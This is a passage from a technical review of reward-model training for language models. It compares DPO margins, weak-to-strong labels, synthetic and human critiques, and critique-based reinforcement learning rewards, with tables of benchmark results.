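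Random sampling has stronger evidence. It beat score-based margins by 1.4 points on RewardBench, where the uncertainty is about ±0.25 points, even though it used only the order of the score differences. Scale may be part of the reason. A score difference of 3 requires an implicit reward gap of 3, but the two units may not match. Margins from the model's own reward gaps avoid this problem. Comparing them with score differences multiplied by a well-chosen constant would show how much scale matters.

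### Lower accuracy and a higher win rate

UltraRM's training data also included UltraFeedback, so a high win rate may partly reflect that dataset's scoring patterns. Its judgments matched those of GPT-4.1-mini on 69% of 512 prompts. Random sampling also led on AlpacaEval 2, with a length-controlled win rate of 14.2%, against 12.4% for score-based margins and 11.7% for plain DPO. These win rates are low because the opponent is a stronger model.

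In a smaller experiment, GPT-4.1-mini judged which preference was stronger, and the pairs came from a random sample of 5,000 UltraFeedback preferences.

| Training on 5,000 preferences | UltraFeedback | RewardBench, overall | Win rate | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 62.8 | 73.1 | – | 7.7 |
| Margin of 1 on every pair | 61.5 | 73.5 | 53.1 | 8.4 |
| Score differences as margins | 61.3 | 73.8 | 56.9 | 10.4 |
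| Score differences as weights | 64.0 | 73.5 | 50.7 | 8.1 |
| Strength comparisons, random | 63.0 | 73.6 | 62.2 | 11.1 |

Training with score-based margins lowered in-distribution accuracy from 62.8% to 61.3%, yet the resulting model's responses won 56.9% of comparisons with plain DPO. The model trained with weights had the highest accuracy but a win rate indistinguishable from an even split. A developer who chose between these two models by held-out accuracy would pick the one whose answers were worse on both measures of generation.

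A fixed margin of 1 on every pair, which contains no information about preference strength, lowered accuracy almost as much as the score differences did. The harm therefore seems to come from having a margin at all, and errors in the scores are not needed to explain it. The score differences also taught the model little about preference strength. On test pairs, the correlation between its reward gaps and the score differences was 0.10, slightly below the 0.12 for plain DPO.

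The win rate was still 3.8 points higher with score-based margins than with the fixed margin. The scores may have helped, or their margins may just have been larger on average. Accuracy measures how well DPO's implicit reward ranks existing responses, while the win rate measures what the model writes. A margin trains the model to keep widening the reward gap between responses it already ranks correctly, which may change its writing without improving its rankings. Measuring a win rate for a separate reward model would require a further stage of reinforcement learning, so these results don't carry over directly.

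The drop in accuracy may also depend on the sample. The same kind of margin raised accuracy by a point in the experiment with 7,500 preferences described earlier, and by 0.7 points with the full dataset. Whether margins or weights produced better answers depended on how long training lasted. A second pass over the full data raised the win rate from 53.7% to 59.5% with weights but lowered it from 61.3% to 56.1% with margins. It also lowered the accuracy of every DPO baseline by two to three points.

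On the 5,000 preferences, the strength comparisons beat score-based margins by 5.3 points in win rate, though the uncertainty ranges overlap on AlpacaEval 2. They also had twice as many training examples as the baselines, so extra training may again explain part of the lead.

Human annotators would make the method expensive. Two comparisons for each of 5,000 preferences come to 10,000 judgements, and each judgement requires reading two pairs of responses, so annotators would read 20,000 pairs on top of the 5,000 they read for the direction labels. By contrast, a strength rating takes one extra click on a pair the annotator has just read. GPT-4.1-mini's judgements were cheap, but they test whether a language model can supply the signal, and people might find the question harder.

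### Labels from a weaker model

In-distribution gains can also mislead when the errors come from a model's labels. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, study weak-to-strong generalisation, where a stronger model learns from labels that a weaker one supplies. They trained a small reward model on correct labels from half of a dataset and used its predicted probabilities as target probabilities for the other half. A larger model then learned from those targets. The accuracy of 8-billion-parameter Llama students trained on HelpSteer3 prompts, in per cent, was:

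| Model | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small teacher | 74.0 | 53.0 | 63.9 |
| Student, teacher's labels | 75.7 | 54.4 | 68.7 |
| Student, with a confidence term | 71.9 | 61.0 | 71.5 |
| Student, with anchoring | 77.6 | 61.2 | 71.8 |
| Student, original labels | 79.3 | 61.0 | 73.5 |

The ordinary student beat its teacher on HelpSteer3 but was only a little better than guessing on Anthropic Helpful, the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. Adding a term that encourages confident predictions, and so discourages copying the teacher's errors, made the student worse on HelpSteer3 but much better on the other two datasets.

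Noisy labels explain only part of this, since the datasets also differ greatly. Preferred responses average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful, and even with the original labels, the student reached only 61.0% on Anthropic Helpful. Le and colleagues report that, across all their out-of-distribution tests, ordinary students scored 6.4 points below models trained on correct labels from the test dataset's own source. Of that gap, 5.2 points remain when the student has correct labels from its training source, and the teacher's labels add about 1.2. The Llama result on Anthropic Helpful is an unusually bad case, since the teacher's labels lowered its score by 6.6 points. A Qwen student in the same test scored a point higher with the teacher's labels than with the original ones.

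Interpreting an out-of-distribution score requires a reference model trained on the same pairs, either with better labels or without the extra annotation. Otherwise, a drop in score caused by different prompts and response styles can be mistaken for overfitting to annotation errors.

Le and colleagues propose anchoring, which penalises the student for moving its internal representations of the responses far from those of the pretrained model. In the Llama example, anchoring improved accuracy on all three datasets, so in-distribution results can improve without hurting transfer. Stopping training early, when accuracy on held-out HelpSteer3 pairs was highest, also helped on all three, but by less. Anchoring was less reliable with Qwen, where the anchored student trained on HelpSteer3 reached 56.8% accuracy on Anthropic Helpful, below both the ordinary student and the teacher.

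## Critiques and written justifications

Unlike a strength rating, a critique gives reasons. A critique of the wrong Mont Blanc answer might point out that water boils below 100 °C at altitude, which also helps with other prompts about boiling. But a critique can also be wrong in more ways than a rating. It can make a false claim, or dwell on a trivial fault and miss the serious one, and still reach the right verdict.

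The effect of errors in a critique depends on how the reward model uses the critique. A reward model that reads a critique with each response still trains on direction labels. Suppose the critique of the full answer makes the false objection that "water boils at 100 °C everywhere". The direction label still favours the full answer, so this pair trains the reward model to give critiques less weight. At test time there is no label to correct the error, and the same objection can lower the score of a good answer. The risk is greatest when the model that writes the critiques is less reliable on new prompts than on the training prompts.

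When the reward model learns to write the justification itself, the next-word loss treats the annotator's words as correct. If a justification contains the false claim about boiling, training makes the model more likely to write that claim. The model generates its verdict after its own justification, so a mistake in the justification can carry over into the verdict.

### Critiques as input

The main test of critiques as input uses models now several generations old. In *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024) started with 5,000 pairs of chatbot responses, each labelled by one person. Six language models wrote short critiques of every response without seeing the other response in the pair. Each reward model used critiques from a single critic in both training and testing, and the baseline used none. All the reward models were trained with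 a margin loss, but annotators had rated the preferred response "slightly better" in 87% of the pairs, so the margin hardly varied.

The experiments started from three checkpoints: the base version of Llama 2 7B, a 35-billion-parameter base model from Cohere, and Command R. Cohere had made Command R by training that base model further, including on a large amount of preference data.

The table shows how each critic changed average RewardBench accuracy, in percentage points. The second column gives the share of each critic's statements that an automatic check found accurate. The check used GPT-4's critiques as its reference, so the column has no figure for GPT-4 Turbo.

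| Critic | Accurate statements | Llama 2 7B base | Cohere 35B base | Command R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | – | 49.7% | 56.5% | 69.5% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 63% | −2.7 | +0.8 | −8.3 |
| Command R | 71% | +1.9 | +2.7 | −3.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 71% | +4.2 | +1.1 | −7.5 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 69% | +3.1 | +2.7 | −4.7 |
| Command R+ | 77% | +5.0 | +4.9 | −8.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | – | +8.3 | +11.5 | +0.9 |

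GPT-4 Turbo's critiques clearly helped both base checkpoints. (Ye and colleagues put the gains at 16 and 14 points, but their category scores don't give those figures, whether the average weights categories or individual prompts equally.)

Critiques from the weakest critic, Llama 2 7B Chat, lowered the 7-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy from 54.5% to 43.1% on reasoning and from 60.0% to 38.8% on safety, but raised it from 20.1% to 56.7% on chat. The plain model's 20.1% on chat is far below guessing, so it must have learned to favour something that tends to go with the worse answer there. Purely random errors in the critiques would pull every score towards 50%, which could explain the rise on chat but not the falls to well below 50% on safety and reasoning. The critiques seem to have changed what the model favoured as well as adding noise. Training from this checkpoint was also sensitive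 to the learning rate, which the researchers had to tune separately for each critic on only 195 pairs.

### Critic quality and the reward model's own ability

The contrast between checkpoints is clearest on PandaLM, a test set of 762 instructions with labels from three people. Every critic, even Llama 2 7B Chat, raised the accuracy of both base checkpoints. The same critiques lowered Command R's accuracy from 63.4% to between 51.3% and 54.7%, depending on the critic.

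The same critique can therefore help one reward model and harm another. The averaging formula from earlier predicts this if v is the squared error of the model's own judgement. Suppose a critique has a squared error of 1. If v is also 1, any weight on the critique below 1 improves the estimate. If v is 0.25, a weight above 0.4 makes the estimate worse. A reward model could in principle learn to give poor critiques little weight, but these models had only 155 training updates to learn this.

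The change of format may also have hurt Command R. It had already learned to judge responses from preference data, presumably without a critique after each one, and the added paragraph may have disrupted that skill whether or not the critique was accurate. That would help explain why Command R+'s critiques, the most accurate from the five critics checked, did as much damage as the weakest critic's, and why GPT-4 Turbo's critiques gave the lowest PandaLM accuracy of all. Adding a neutral paragraph to each response would show how much of the loss comes from the format.

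The results by category also only partly fit the idea of relative ability. Command R started at 90.3% accuracy on reasoning, and every critic lowered that score. On hard chat, where it started at 73.9%, four of the six critics raised its score, with GPT-4 Turbo adding 8.6 points. But every critic also lowered its score on chat, its weakest category at 38.6%.

### How many plain pairs a critique replaces

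Ye and colleagues also trained the 35-billion-parameter base model on 5,000 to 200,000 pairs, with and without critiques from Command R+. The critiques helped most with up to 50,000 pairs, and at 200,000 the two versions scored about the same. The margin that Meta dropped for Llama 3 also helped less as the number of direction labels grew.

A reward model trained on 5,000 preference pairs with strong critiques from GPT-4 Turbo scored higher than one trained on 200,000 pairs without critiques. The researchers used GPT-4 Turbo's critiques only with the smallest dataset, so this comparison doesn't show whether they would still help a model trained on 200,000 pairs.

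The introduction to the work equates one high-quality critique with about 40 plain pairs, but the scaling results give a different rate for each critic:

| Critic, with 5,000 pairs | Plain pairs needed for the same score | Plain pairs per critiqued pair |
|---|---|---|
| Command R or Llama 2 70B Chat | about 62,000 | 12 |
| Command R+ | about 90,000 | 18 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | more than 200,000 | more than 40 |

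The figure of 40 is therefore a minimum for GPT-4 Turbo, and more than twice the rate for any other critic. The paper's conclusion also uses a different unit from its introduction. It equates 40 plain pairs with one critiqued pair, which contains two critiques, so each critique would be worth 20 plain pairs.

These rates don't count the critiques needed after training. If a developer uses the reward model to score a million responses, the critic has to write a million critiques. The comparison is therefore between a reward model on its own and one that also receives critiques from GPT-4 Turbo.

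Ye and colleagues argue that the critiques do more than pass on the critic's knowledge. When they asked Command R+ to score responses directly, it ranked only 6.7% of the reasoning pairs correctly, far fewer than the reward models that read its critiques. But they counted ties as errors, and many of Command R+'s errors on reasoning were ties. If nearly all were, breaking ties at random would have raised its accuracy to about 50%, and the reward models would still have done better, but by much less.

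### Human justifications as training targets

For the HelpSteer2-Preference model that learned to write annotators' justifications before its verdict, Wang and colleagues started from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. The full version used up to three justifications per pair, and a second copy of each example with the responses swapped. The other versions in the table each remove one part of this recipe. RewardBench accuracy, in per cent, was:

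| Training text | Overall | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full version | 88.1 | 94.4 | 82.2 | 90.9 | 84.9 |
| Only one justification per pair | 86.1 | 96.1 | 71.7 | 89.5 | 87.2 |
| No swapped copies | 86.8 | 95.8 | 76.1 | 89.5 | 86.0 |
| Verdict sentence without further explanation | 88.4 | 96.4 | 78.7 | 93.4 | 85.3 |
| Label only | 90.0 | 96.1 | 80.0 | 93.1 | 90.9 |

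The same Llama model without this training scored 84.0%, so training improved all five versions. But the model trained on the label alone beat the full version by 1.9 points, and scalar reward models trained on the same pairs did better still. Removing the explanation but keeping the verdict sentence made almost no difference overall, though about half of the verdict sentences include the word "because" and so still give some reasons.

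Annotation errors could explain why the justifications did harm, but so could the loss function. A full justification averages about 100 words, and only a few of them name the winner. The next-word loss counts every word, so the model is trained mostly to imitate the annotator's prose, whereas the label-only version is trained only to choose the winner. Even flawless justifications would have this disadvantage. Giving the verdict more weight in the loss would be a simple way to test this explanation.

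Wang and colleagues suggest that the model may learn implicitly why one response is better, and that this may work better than following a human explanation. They also suspect that comparing two responses is harder than scoring one. That could explain why the scalar models lead, but not why the label-only model does, since it also compares two responses. They caution that the dataset is small and that annotators had little guidance on how to write their justifications, so more structured ones might give a different result.

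When the researchers used one justification per pair, they took it from an annotator whose rating matched the final one. The larger set has nearly four times as many justifications but is less selective, since it includes near-ties and annotators who disagreed with the final rating. It still raised the overall score by two points. This fits random error, which the extra justifications would help to average out.

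Almost all of that gain came from hard chat, the category closest to the training data, while chat and reasoning got worse. Compared with the label alone, the full justifications also raised the hard chat score by 2.2 points and lowered the reasoning score by 6.0. The model may have learned reasons that suit general conversation but work poorly for mathematics and code.

### Rewarding critiques that match human ones

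More recent work uses reinforcement learning to train generative reward models, which write a critique before giving a verdict. The model writes several critiques of the same pair of responses, and training reinforces those that end in the right verdict. The model doesn't have to imitate anyone's wording, but with only two possible verdicts, a poor critique can easily end in the right one.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, compared models' critiques with human ones from HelpSteer3 to measure how often a correct verdict comes with a flawed critique. Among correct verdicts, the critique's main points overlapped too little with the human's in 26% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter generative reward model. These rates may overstate the problem, because a critique that gives a different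 but sound reason also counts as flawed.

The researchers then added a bonus for critiques whose main points match the human's, as judged by a language model, GPT-5 mini. On 49 critiques that the researchers had checked themselves, GPT-5 mini judged 86% correctly when it could compare them with a human critique and 49%, no better than chance, when it could not. The human critique made its judgments fairly reliable, although about one bonus decision in seven would still be wrong.

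Giving a 7-billion-parameter model the bonus only when its verdict was right raised its average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The published average is 64.8%, but the seven scores listed beside it average 63.4%.) When the model could also earn the bonus with a wrong verdict, the average was 62.8%.

Errors in judging critiques can do much more harm when the verdict is wrong than when it is correct, even if the error rate is the same. Wang, Wang and colleagues found that critiques behind wrong verdicts are almost always flawed. If 5% of them are sound, compared with 70% of those behind correct verdicts, and the judge errs 14% of the time in either direction, then about three-quarters of the bonuses for wrong verdicts go to flawed critiques, compared with 7% of the bonuses for correct ones. Checking the verdict first restricts the bonuses to correct verdicts, where most go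 to sound critiques.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, compared imitation with reinforcement learning on the same 12,000 human critiques from HelpSteer3. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks, in per cent, was:

| Training | Qwen3 4B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| Imitating the 12,000 critiques | 61.4 | 65.2 |
| Using the same critiques as a reward | 65.9 | 66.6 |
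| Rewarding correct verdicts only, 60,000 pairs | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| EnGRICH, 60,000 pairs | 69.2 | 70.3 |

Imitation barely changed the Qwen model's accuracy on HelpSteer3, the source of the critiques, but lowered it from 52.3% to 46.2% on RewardBench 2. This is consistent with overfitting to the text. The Gemma model, however, improved on both tests. The two models had almost the same average before training, so a difference in general judging ability can't explain the different results.

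Using the critiques as a reward worked better for both models, but much of the gain may come from reinforcement learning itself, because the method also rewards correct verdicts. Separating the two effects would require a run on the same 12,000 pairs without the critiques.

### When the scoring of critiques is less accurate

Most preference datasets contain no human critiques, so both teams trained a helper model to score critiques where human ones were missing. Their experiments with weaker helpers come close to a test of critique quality. Wang, Wang and colleagues found that a fixed helper became less accurate as the reward model's critiques changed during training, and that it produced a worse reward model than a helper they kept updating.

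EnGRICH's helper lists the points that a good critique of a pair should cover, and a second model checks which of them the critique gets right. Training the helper further makes these lists more accurate. When Li and colleagues skipped that training, the Gemma model's average fell from 70.3% to 66.7%, slightly below the 67.4% it reached when only correct verdicts were rewarded. The less accurate helper removed the whole benefit, but a 0.7-point difference between single runs is too small to show that it did harm.

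Both teams also tried using critique scores only on the pairs that had human critiques and rewarding only correct verdicts on the rest. The first team found that this did worse than ignoring the critiques altogether. They call the result catastrophic and blame conflicting rewards. Li and colleagues' version averaged 67.4%, the same as with verdicts alone, so the mixture may waste the critiques more than it does harm.

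Accuracy also rose steadily as Li and colleagues increased the number of human critiques from zero to 12,000, keeping all 60,000 pairs and direction labels the same. This is better evidence for the value of the text than the comparison with imitation, because neither the pairs nor the form of training changed. It doesn't show how bad critiques would affect accuracy, since all the critiques came from the same carefully filtered dataset.

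The starting model also has to be able to use critiques. HelpSteer3-Preference reports that Wang, Zeng and colleagues failed to train a generative reward model from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, but succeeded with a related 49-billion-parameter model that already reasoned before answering. Their best generative models scored 84.2% on RM-Bench and 75.1% on JudgeBench, a test of whether models can tell correct answers from incorrect ones, compared with 82.4% and 73.7% for their best scalar models. Averaging the scores from 32 critiques raised the generative results to 85.5% and 78.6%, so some of the errors in the model's critiques were random. But even one critique took more than a hundred times the computation of a scalar score.

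When answers can be checked, developers can judge a critique by its results instead of comparing it with a human one. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) applies this to mathematics. A model uses the critique to revise its answer several times, and the critique earns more reward the more often the revised answer is correct. Adding this reward made a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model better at both solving problems and critiquing solutions. The same check would catch a critic who insists that water boils at 100 °C on Mont Blanc, but it couldn't show whether the full answer's explanation justifies the extra length.
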